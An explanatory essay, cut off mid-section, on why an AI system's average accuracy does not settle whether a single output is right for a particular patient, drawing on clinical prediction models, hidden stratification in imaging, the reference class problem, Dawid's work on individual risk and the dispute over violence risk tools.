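# Average accuracy and the accuracy of a single AI output for a particular patient, site or jurisdiction

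## What an average score measures

Developers usually judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its average performance over many test cases, while a doctor, patient or lawyer uses it on one case. A strong average is good evidence about the system as a whole, but it does not show whether a particular output is correct. This gap matters equally for clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition, for imaging models, which label scans, and for language models that answer medical and legal questions.

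An output is the answer, label or risk estimate a model gives for one case. A test set is a collection of cases for which the testers already have the correct answers. An aggregate metric summarises the model's performance over the whole test set in a single number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. A model that gets 950 of 1,000 cases right has an accuracy of 95%.

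### The common metrics

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 894 women to evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when the estimated risk is 10% or higher. That threshold divides the women as follows.

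| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Estimated risk below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Accuracy is 710 out of 894, or 79%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model clears, 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive outputs that are correct, 414 of 578, or 72%. A woman who knows only that ADNEX flagged her should look at the 72%. The 95% describes women who turned out to have cancer, and she does not yet know whether she is one of them. (Positive predictive value also shifts with how common the condition is at a given hospital.)

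Accuracy counts all errors equally, but surgeons consider a missed cancer worse than a false alarm. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a malignant tumour justifies, so the 20 missed cancers matter far more than any 20 of the 164 false alarms. Accuracy can also be high when a program finds no cases of a disease. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a program that always outputs "no" is 99% accurate.

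Two further metrics assess the probabilities themselves, without a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a random case with the condition a higher score than a random case without it. ADNEX reached 0.91; random guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then come near the 10% threshold. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies in groups of cases. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 30%, about 60 of them should have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the women had 434 malignant tumours, 23% more than the roughly 353 its estimates implied.

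### How high current averages are

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose language models. One part used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% correctly, GPT-5.2 94.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%. Gemini got 13 questions wrong and UpToDate Expert AI got 58 wrong. Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, which is too small a difference to rank them.

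The general models also scored higher than the specialised tools on 500 items measuring agreement with expert clinicians, and on 100 real queries from physicians, where blinded doctors judged the answers. On the real queries, the general models did better on average and on most individual questions, but the lower-ranked tool gave the better answer on some.

The ranking is in dispute. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers raised concerns about contamination, the possibility that general models had seen the examination questions and answers during training. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, while the lead researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the results and the disclosures. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence first, but the company had helped to develop the data collection and paid the physicians who judged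 the answers. The physicians' queries are better evidence than the public benchmarks, because the concern about contamination applies mainly to the benchmarks. But there were only 100 queries, and UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the sample. Nobody in the dispute has shown that any of these tools improves patient outcomes.

### Three things "accurate" can mean

Calling an output accurate can mean that it matches the facts. If ADNEX flags a woman's tumour as suspicious, the flag is accurate in this sense if the pathologist finds cancer after the surgeon removes the tumour. A language model's statement of a drug's maximum dose is accurate if it is true. Accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value are all calculated by counting such matches.

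A probability can also be described in terms of a group. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with an estimated five-year risk of death of 0.3. A doctor can explain that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model leads us to expect 30 to die within five years and 70 to survive. Nobody knows which group this patient will be in, and her outcome alone can neither confirm nor refute the estimate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the general point that data allow us to measure average outcomes over large enough groups, but never an individual probability.

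A single probability is well founded if it matches the frequency of the outcome among similar patients and would change little if the model were trained on a fresh sample of data. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, a model named CRASH estimates a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The risk is high anywhere in that range, so the interval hardly affects the decision. In other cases, the uncertainty can change the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 0.05 or more. The usual calculation puts his risk at 0.051, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model's parameters lowers it to 0.047, so he would no longer choose the biopsy.

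Improving a model's probabilities can reduce the number of correct labels. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's underestimates, the metrics that reward correct probabilities improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The corrected model detected more of the cancers and produced more false alarms.

Whether an answer is correct can depend on where the user is. Suppose one state requires landlords to give 30 days' notice and a neighbouring state requires 60. A test set with an answer key from the first state will count "30 days" as correct every time, even though it is wrong for tenants in the second. Medical answers have the same problem where guidelines or drug approvals differ between countries.

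### Chance and missing knowledge

An output can be uncertain because the outcome is partly a matter of chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge that somebody could in principle supply (epistemic uncertainty). *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms for clinical models. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains among patients with identical values on every predictor in the best possible model. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about what that model is.

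Epistemic uncertainty can be divided by its source. Estimation uncertainty comes from training on one sample of patients rather than another. Model uncertainty comes from the developers' choices, such as the type of algorithm. Applicability uncertainty comes from differences in measurement and in patients between where the model was built and where doctors use it. More data of the same kind mainly reduces estimation uncertainty. In an experiment on ovarian tumours, Barreñada and colleagues retrained one model on many random samples and recorded how far each patient's estimated risk moved. The central 95% of estimates for one patient spanned 0.22 on average with 400 patients per sample, and 0.04 with 10,000. Model and applicability uncertainty barely shrank with the larger samples.

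*Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* uses a US health survey to estimate the probability that a person's immune system is primed to react to allergens, and its estimates include both kinds of uncertainty. Patients with a middling level of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, get a probability of 0.443. The paper classes the uncertainty in that figure as aleatoric because some people with these markers are sensitized and others are not. The estimate for people with low IgE and very high eosinophils depends on only 36 participants, so its uncertainty is largely epistemic.

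Calling the 0.443 "irreducible" is too strong, though. Each of those patients is either already sensitised or not, and an allergy test could help show which. The uncertainty is irreducible only for someone who knows nothing about the patient beyond these two markers. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state. How much uncertainty counts as chance therefore depends on the model. A doctor given a middling probability needs to know whether a further test exists.

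Collecting more records does not always remove ignorance, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example involving two situations, A and B, and a hidden fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In A, every label is a fair coin flip unrelated to the hidden fact. In B, the label equals the hidden fact. All the training data come from A, but the model must predict labels in B. Even a billion cases from A leave the initial one bit of uncertainty unchanged, while a single case from B removes it. In a noisy version, a small share of the training data comes from B. If that share is one in 1,000, a few dozen training cases provide almost no information about B, and useful learning takes on the order of 1,000 cases or more. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone in the training data may be in situation B.

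### From the success rate to the single case

The reasoning that takes people from a test result to a patient is short:

1. The model is right in 95% of test cases.
2. This patient is a case.
3. So this output is 95% likely to be right.

The inference from an AI system's average accuracy to the likely accuracy of a single output is a statistical syllogism. It can be a good argument, but it assumes that the case is like a random draw from the test set, and people rarely state this assumption. The assumption involves two steps, one from the test set to a wider population and one from that population to the patient.

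*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for using the average error on a test set to estimate the expected error in a population. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model cannot have been trained on them, and the test must include enough cases, drawn independently from one distribution. The expected error is E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ scores the discrepancy between the output f(X) and the truth Y, and E averages over the whole distribution. Because the expected error is itself an average, even an infinitely large test that determined it exactly would not give the error for a particular patient.

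*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). With 95% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. When questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be much larger than this formula gives. Miller found it to be three times as large on one reading test with several questions per passage.

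Such an interval describes an average over many cases, though it is easily misread as a statement about one. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, criticizes an argument that makes this mistake about a card game the player wins 75% of the time. Its proponents calculated an interval of 74–76% for 10,000 deals, widened it as the deals became fewer, and got 12–99% for a single deal. Dawid objects that a single deal has a success rate of either 0 or 100%, so the interval describes nothing. The chance of winning that deal is 75%, however many deals anyone has recorded.

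Few language-model benchmarks sample their items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on conveniently available data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Items chosen for convenience tend to be unrepresentative in predictable ways. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of skill with harder numbers. Medical exam questions may have similar quirks.

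Even with perfect sampling, an average may not apply to a particular patient. Dawid's condition for applying it is exchangeability, which is weaker than requiring identical cases and holds when you have no sufficient reason to distinguish one case from another. If you know nothing about the students in a class, you can reasonably take the class's failure rate as the chance that Karl will fail. Once you learn that Karl is particularly bright, you cannot, even though the class's failure rate has not changed. Exchangeability therefore depends on what the user knows. Dawid also gives the real example of the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure appears to come from a genetics company's website, where the risk was listed as "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Whether it was also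 Jolie's own risk depends on what else her doctors knew about her.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test set of 1,000 cases contains 900 adults and 100 children.

| Group | Cases | Correct outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Children | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A doctor who knows only that a case was drawn at random from the 1,000 should be 95% confident in the model's output. If the doctor also knows that the patient is a child, that confidence should fall to 68% for the same model, because children are a tenth of the cases but account for 32 of the 50 errors. The doctor can't learn this from a report that prints only the bottom row.

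The 95% is still useful to a hospital, which should expect about 50 errors if it runs the model on 1,000 patients in the same mix. Barreñada and colleagues argue that benefit across a population is enough to justify a strategy based on a model, even when its individual estimates are unreliable. That is reasonable for the hospital's decision, but the child's parents need the 68%. With only 100 cases, that figure has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 77%. It is also an average over children who differ in age, illness and much else.

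## Which group a single case should be compared with

When an overall success rate doesn't fit a patient, the natural correction is to use the rate for a narrower group that the patient belongs to. For a child, a doctor would replace the overall 95% with the 68% for children, which can change what the doctor does next. But narrow groups contain few test cases, and every patient belongs to many groups at once.

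### Subgroups that nobody labelled

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a model that looks for pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. The scans came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, whose labels recorded whether a scan showed a pneumothorax but no other details about it. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

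The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflects the easier group. A drain means that somebody has already found and treated the pneumothorax, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

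The model had probably learned, in part, to recognise drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports this with evidence from two datasets, in which the model's confidence that a scan showed pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition.

Oakden-Rayner's team use the term hidden stratification for cases where a test set contains unlabelled subgroups on which the model performs differently. They found it in a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. That model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and about 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Because there were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed roughly four, its true detection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

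Testers can ask experts to list and label such subgroups in advance, but the experts may not think of the one that matters. Testers can also read through the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but they may overlook a rare pattern. A third option is to have an algorithm sort the scans into clusters. On the pneumothorax cases, simple clustering produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of scans had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. The same method found almost nothing useful in a collection of bone X-rays.

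*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospitals can compare only the groups they have recorded, such as men and women, while a model may fail because of a property of the image signal that clinical logs don't record. Clustering can miss such a property too, because it works on a network's internal representation of the images, and training pushes networks to discard the kind of nuisance variation that may be causing the errors.

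*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in models that process both images and text, which can be accurate overall but fail badly on particular findings. It also cautions that a model will look worse on a demographic group with more of the hard findings, even if it handles each finding equally well in every group. The researchers therefore sampled the same mix of findings and labels for every group before comparing them.

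### A subgroup found by search

With drains, somebody noticed a pattern and then measured it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, instead searched for groups of images on which the usual ranking of models is reversed.

Models that are more accurate on data from their training sources are usually more accurate on data from elsewhere too, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. This would reassure a hospital choosing a model, because the best model in the published tests would probably also be the best locally. Salaudeen's team checked whether the pattern holds within parts of the new data. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to detect whether a scan showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth.

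Their method, OODSelect, starts from a grid that records which model got which image right. It gives every image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(a, b) + λ(S − Σw)²

where a is the list of the models' accuracies on held-out data from the training sources, b is the list of their accuracies on the selected images, and S is the number of images the researchers want to select. The correlation uses a standard transformation of the accuracies. The second term penalises selections of the wrong size, with λ setting how heavily.

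Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the new data was 0.86. On a selection of 55,000 of those images (77%), it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the original data tended to be less accurate on the selection. The overall correlation was still positive because those models gained more on the remaining 16,433 images than they lost on the 55,000.

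Searching through so many images could turn up a reversed correlation by chance, so the researchers measured the correlation on models that had played no part in choosing the images. The correlation stayed strongly positive for random selections of images and was near zero for the most frequently misclassified images, so hard images or bad labels alone don't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and the models used for the check had different architectures.

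The size of the effect varies a lot between datasets. In tissue slides from two hospitals, the reversed selections covered roughly a quarter and 40% of the images. In drawings and photographs of everyday objects, they covered 6%. The team also tested general vision-language models without training them on the task and found no reversal (the correlation on the selected chest X-rays was 0.94). They do not call this robustness, because those models may have seen the public images during training.

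Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That claim is stronger than the correlations show. A correlation of −0.60 means that models that did better on their home data tended to do worse on these images, but it doesn't show that the best model came last.

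The researchers selected the 55,000 images by how 1,800 models performed on them, and a doctor has no such record for a new patient's scan. The selected images did differ from the full set in ways a doctor could look up, including sex, race and the presence of medical devices. One category of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs) was also more common among them, at 68% against 61% overall, but a difference that small would not tell a doctor which group a new scan belongs to.

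### How quickly the cases run out

Suppose a hospital has identified the right features and wants the model's error rate for patients who share them. If the test set includes 60 such patients and the model got all 60 right, its error rate for this group could still be 5%.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce no errors at least 5% of the time is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For reasonably large n, that p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

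| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These are the best possible results for each sample size, since a single error would raise every bound. The rule also assumes that nobody chose the group because it had no errors. In a large test set, some small groups will have no errors by luck.

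Matching on more features quickly shrinks the groups. Dividing a test set of 10,000 chest X-rays by sex, five age bands, four makes of scanner and three levels of smoking gives 120 groups, with an average of 83 scans each. Separating portable scanners from fixed ones gives 240 groups of about 42 scans, and even if the AI makes no errors on 42 scans, its true error rate could still be as high as 7%. If the patient has also had lung surgery, as one patient in 20 has, only about two comparable scans remain. To show an error rate below 1% in each of the 240 groups, the testers would need at least 72,000 scans, spread evenly across the groups, with no errors.

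The overall accuracy is precise, but it describes a mixture of patients who may be quite unlike the doctor's patient. The rate among close matches is more relevant, but there may be too few of them to estimate it precisely enough to use. A larger test set allows matching on more features, but each added yes-or-no feature that splits the cases evenly doubles the number of cases needed for the same precision.

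### The reference class problem

Even when samples are large, a single case can belong to groups for which the model's accuracy differs. Suppose the patient is 82 and the scan came from a portable machine. In the test set, the model was right for 97% of 400 patients over 80, and for 82% of 300 scans from portable machines. Only three scans belong to both groups. The model got all three right, but that is compatible with an error rate as high as 63%, so it doesn't settle whether the doctor should expect the output to be right 97% of the time or 82%.

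A reference class is the group of cases whose success or event rate somebody applies to a single case. The English logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing one in *The Logic of Chance* (1876). He wrote that everything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things". His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged 50, would live to 61. Smith belongs with Englishmen of 50 and with people who have consumption, and the two groups have very different chances of reaching 61.

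The twentieth-century philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach named the problem and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one candidate class contains the other, as the class of all patients contains children. It doesn't help with the 82-year-old, because patients over 80 and portable scans only partly overlap, and the overlap is too small to give a reliable rate. In general, the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other. The test results give both rates correctly but don't determine which one to use.

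Several philosophers have proposed criteria for choosing the right class. Wesley Salmon proposed using a class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* notes that nobody can verify any requirement of this kind with finite data and computing power, because it covers every possible way of dividing the data. James Franklin proposed matching on all relevant features, meaning those with which the outcome varies. This sensibly leaves out eye colour, but for a patient with many relevant features it again produces groups of two or three.

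Knowledge from outside the test set can help in choosing the comparison group. If radiologists know that portable machines produce blurrier images, and that blur makes the model less accurate, they have a reason to give the 82% more weight. But they still don't know how accurate the model is on blurred images of people over 80. Training a machine-learning model also involves this choice, because it in effect determines which cases the model treats as alike. Two equally accurate models can group cases differently and give the same patient different outputs.

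### What a 20% risk could mean for one person

Dawid's survey divides theories of probability into those that treat it as a property of groups and those that treat it as a property of single events. Defining probability for single events might seem to avoid the need to choose a comparison group. The table shows what a stated risk of 20% for one patient means under each of the main theories.

| View | What "20%" means | Difficulty |
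|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The event happens in 20% of a long run of similar cases | Someone has to choose the similar cases |
| Propensity, or chance | This patient's situation has a 20% tendency to produce the event | Nobody knows how to measure the tendency except by looking at a group |
| Personal | The forecaster would bet on the event at odds of 4 to 1 against | Forecasters with different information or opinions give different figures |
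| Logical | The evidence supports the event to a degree of 20% | There is no agreed way to calculate the degree |
| Classical | The event covers 20% of the equally likely possibilities | A patient's future, unlike a deck of cards, has no obvious list of equally likely possibilities |

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that changing the definition of probability does not help. Some versions of the classical, logical, propensity and personal views have reference class problems of their own. Other versions avoid them, but Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. For example, a forecaster whose 20% is based only on personal opinion has no reference class problem, but also gives a patient no reason to rely on the forecast.

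*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this point in reply to the philosopher Fuller's suggestion that probabilities about individuals be treated as degrees of belief, not propensities. It accepts that judgments about individual cases are a problem, but argues that Fuller's suggestion doesn't settle the most important question, which is what objective facts should constrain the belief. For the 82-year-old, the question is again whether to use 97% or 82%.

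Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer might match Sam with people of the same age, sex, smoking habits, diet and physical activity, and use their death rate. Dawid regards such a figure as extremely useful, but it depends on which features the insurer chose and may leave out other things the insurer knows about Sam. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle at Sam's true risk as the insurer added more features, and no practical way to get such evidence, because the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam.

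Adding data of another kind can make it harder to choose a comparison group. Suppose the student Karl fails 10% of his examinations, and 40% of students fail the statistics paper. (The percentages here are invented.) If nothing else distinguishes the papers or the students, each rate on its own is a reasonable estimate of Karl's risk of failing statistics, but the two disagree. Someone with the full table of results ought to combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the paper. Dawid notes that a method for this exists in principle, but it requires advanced mathematics and is hard to carry out. Users of a language model face the same problem if it answers 95% of questions about drug doses correctly but only 70% of questions about kidney patients, and they ask about a dose for a kidney patient.

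Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster who gives each case its own probability and then checking the forecasts against groups of outcomes. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is right on average. But on the odd-numbered days alone, it rains either every time or never, so the forecasts fail there. Dawid's full test requires the forecasts to match the observed frequencies in every group that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. He shows that any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass this test must converge as the sequence goes on.

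This comes closer than anything else in Dawid's survey to an objective risk for each individual, but it still falls short. The agreement holds only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of people and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass whatever happens. A forecaster who also knows the wind speed will get different figures, which are equally valid given that extra information. Dawid says in a footnote that objective individual risks do not exist.

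### Why one outcome cannot test a stated risk

One patient's outcome cannot confirm or refute a stated risk. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of a heart attack within ten years and she has one, she may be among the one in five patients at that risk who do. If she doesn't have one, that outcome would also have been likely if her true risk were 5% or 40%.

A single outcome provides a little evidence about which of two models is better. If one model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack at 20% and another at 40%, a heart attack is twice as probable under the second model, and its absence is a third more probable under the first. Neither outcome is nearly enough to show which model is better, and a single case can disprove a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

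A model's calibration can be tested on a group of 100 patients who each have a stated risk of 20%. If the outcomes are independent and the stated risks are right, usually between 12 and 28 patients will have the event, so 35 would mean that something is wrong with the model. But even a perfect result for the group gives little information about the individual patients.

Data with one outcome per person contain no information about how far individual risks differ from the group rate. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) shows this with two imaginary populations of offenders. In one, every person has a 60% chance of committing another violent offence, while in the other, 60% of people are certain to do so and 40% never will. For two people drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, the chance that exactly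 one does is 0.48, and the chance that neither does is 0.16. The probabilities also match for samples of any other size.

Researchers could tell the two populations apart by observing each person repeatedly. Over five periods, people in the second would have the same outcome every time, while most people in the first would have mixed records. Doctors can sometimes do this for migraines or epileptic seizures, using a patient's history to estimate that patient's risk. They can't do it for death or a first diagnosis of cancer.

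### The dispute over margins of error for one person

A long argument in forensic psychology turned on the difference between a group's rate and one person's own risk. Courts and hospitals use scoring tools to estimate the risk that someone will be violent. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts people into nine categories. In the data behind it, 41 of the 116 people in the fifth category went on to commit another violent offence, or 35%. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated two margins of error for that figure. For the group, the 95% interval ran from 27% to 44%. For an individual in the group, they gave an interval from 3% to 91%. The individual intervals were about as wide in every category, and they concluded that the results were virtually meaningless for individuals. (The card game that Dawid criticises, with its interval of 12–99% for one deal, was their illustration.)

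Both margins came from a standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson for the uncertainty in a proportion p̂ observed in n people:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

This gives the interval for the group when p̂ = 0.35 and n = 116. Hart, Michie and Cooke kept p̂ at 0.35 and set n to 1 to get the interval for the individual.

Imrey and Dawid show that the second calculation has no statistical meaning. A sample of one person contains either no reoffenders or one, so nobody could observe the 0.35 of a reoffender that the calculation uses. Even with possible inputs, the formula is an approximation that is unreliable in tiny samples. If the true risk is 20%, a supposed 95% interval from one person contains it only 80% of the time. Most importantly, the formula estimates the rate in a group. Reducing n makes that estimate less certain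 but does not turn it into an estimate of one member's personal risk.

Later versions of the argument used regression and also failed. One applied a formula for outcomes that vary continuously, such as height, to an outcome that either happens or does not. In another, from 2013, researchers calculated valid intervals but misinterpreted them. The intervals described the average risk of everyone with a given score. They were wide because the researchers had data on only 90 offenders, of whom 16 had reoffended, and they would narrow with more offenders.

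Replying to their critics in *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) pointed out that tools built from groups inform life-and-death decisions about individuals, and reasonably asked how precise the tools are in the individual case. They had also described their method as ad hoc, and recognised that one alternative was to accept that nobody can calculate a margin of error for an individual from such data. Imrey and Dawid argue that this alternative is correct. The data contain no measurement of an individual's risk, but an interval from 3% to 91% suggests that such a risk exists and that the tool measures it badly.

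Imrey and Dawid are right about the statistics, and the individual intervals should be ignored. They call the figure that a tool produces an individualized risk, meaning the rate among people who share certain listed characteristics with this person. They distinguish it from an individual risk, which belongs to the person alone. Keeping the two apart removes most of the confusion, including in medicine, where "your risk is 20%" nearly always refers to an individualized risk.

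The group intervals raise a more ordinary question about sample size. Hart, Michie and Cooke observed that many of them overlapped, and concluded that the nine categories distinguished only three levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid fitted a curve through all nine categories at once, so each estimate also used data from the other categories. This narrowed the interval for the fifth category to 27–35% and, by the same overlap criterion, gave five distinct levels. Both improvements depend on assuming that risk rises smoothly from one category to the next. All nine people in the top category had reoffended, yet the curve gave an interval of 76–89%. That may well be nearer the truth than 100%, but it comes partly from the assumption of a smooth rise.

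### When group rates are enough

Even if individual risks can't be determined, someone who makes many decisions may still have reason to act on these figures.

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, half belong to a group in which 10% will have a serious complication, and half to a group in which 40% will. A preventive treatment costs 25 units per patient and always works, while each complication costs 100. Treating a patient is therefore worthwhile if their risk is above 25%.

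| Policy | Patients treated | Complications | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 250 | 25,000 |
| Treat everybody | 1,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Treat the 40% group only | 500 | 50 | 17,500 |

The overall rate of 25% is exactly at the threshold, so a hospital that knew only the average would have no reason to prefer either of the first two policies. Using the group rates saves 7,500 units. The saving is the same whether all 500 people in the higher group have a 40% risk, or 200 of them are certain to have a complication and 300 are certain not to, so the hospital does not need to know which is true or believe that individual risks exist.

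Imrey and Dawid defend violence risk tools by arguing that if a tool can distinguish groups with high and low rates of violence, and courts act on the difference, there will be less violence and fewer needless restrictions, even if nobody can ever say which offenders account for the improvement. Other defenders of the tools made the practical case more sharply in a letter also headed *Authors' reply*. They argued that courts will make decisions anyway, and that declining to use the best available rates makes those decisions less accurate, causing avoidable harm to victims, unnecessary restriction of offenders, or both.

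Group rates can also guide a single decision. Imrey and Dawid compare a coin toss with a 50% chance that someone will attempt murder in the coming week. The two outcomes are equally unpredictable, but the risk of attempted murder is a good reason to consider protective action now.

The first of the argument's two limits concerns who bears the errors. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025) objects that developers train models to minimise the average error over all patients, so common conditions shape the model and rare ones hardly count. It gives illustrative figures of 95% accuracy on typical cases and 60% on rare ones, and argues that every patient is entitled to individual consideration. The essay is right that a low total harm can hide serious harm to a few people. Its remedies, though, mostly improve the averages. It proposes reporting accuracy on rare cases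 separately and giving more weight to errors that do severe harm, and a hospital can do both while still following group rates. It also proposes judging reliability for the individual patient, but this is limited by the rule of three, because rare cases have few comparable records.

The other limit is that the calculation above justifies using the 40% rate only if the hospital knows nothing more. If a test could identify the 200 people in the higher group who will have complications, treating only them would reduce the total cost to 10,000, so the hospital should be willing to pay up to 15 units per person to test all 500. Similarly, a pneumothorax model's success across all scans doesn't justify a radiologist ignoring the absence of a drain.

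It is harder to say how readily a group rate should be set aside because a case looks special. Imrey and Dawid accept that a court should take account of a physical incapacity that makes violence impossible, whatever the tool predicts. They also point to half a century of research in which statistical predictions have usually matched or beaten expert judgment, perhaps because people are too quick to build a story around the details of a case. The evidence on violence tools is mixed, and a review they cite found signs that evaluations differed depending on who wrote them. A good reason to depart from the group rate is usually a strong, specific fact rather than a general impression that this patient is different.

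If Dawid were asked about a prisoner being considered for release, he would start from everything he knew about the man and others like him, and give the probability at which he would be willing to bet. Other people could judge how far to trust that figure by checking his past forecasts against what happened. But forecasts that use a lot of personal detail are hard to check because few past cases resemble them. He therefore sees a case for deliberately using only a few characteristics, which the law could specify, and accepting a cruder figure that is more likely to be right for the group it describes. The prisoner could still appeal by arguing that the list left out something important about him, but he would have to make that case.

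## Equally accurate models that disagree about the same case

Equally accurate models can give different outputs for the same case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The output for a patient may therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models the hospital happened to buy.

Two equally accurate models can disagree about the same case whenever their accuracy is below 100%. Suppose each gives the right yes-or-no answer in 950 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 95%. They agree on every case if they get the same 50 wrong, but they disagree on 100 cases, or one in ten, if they have no errors in common.

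### The conflict ratio

To measure disagreement about one case, researchers first have to decide which models count as equally accurate. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define the set as

R = {g in H : acc(g) ≥ acc(g₀) − ε}

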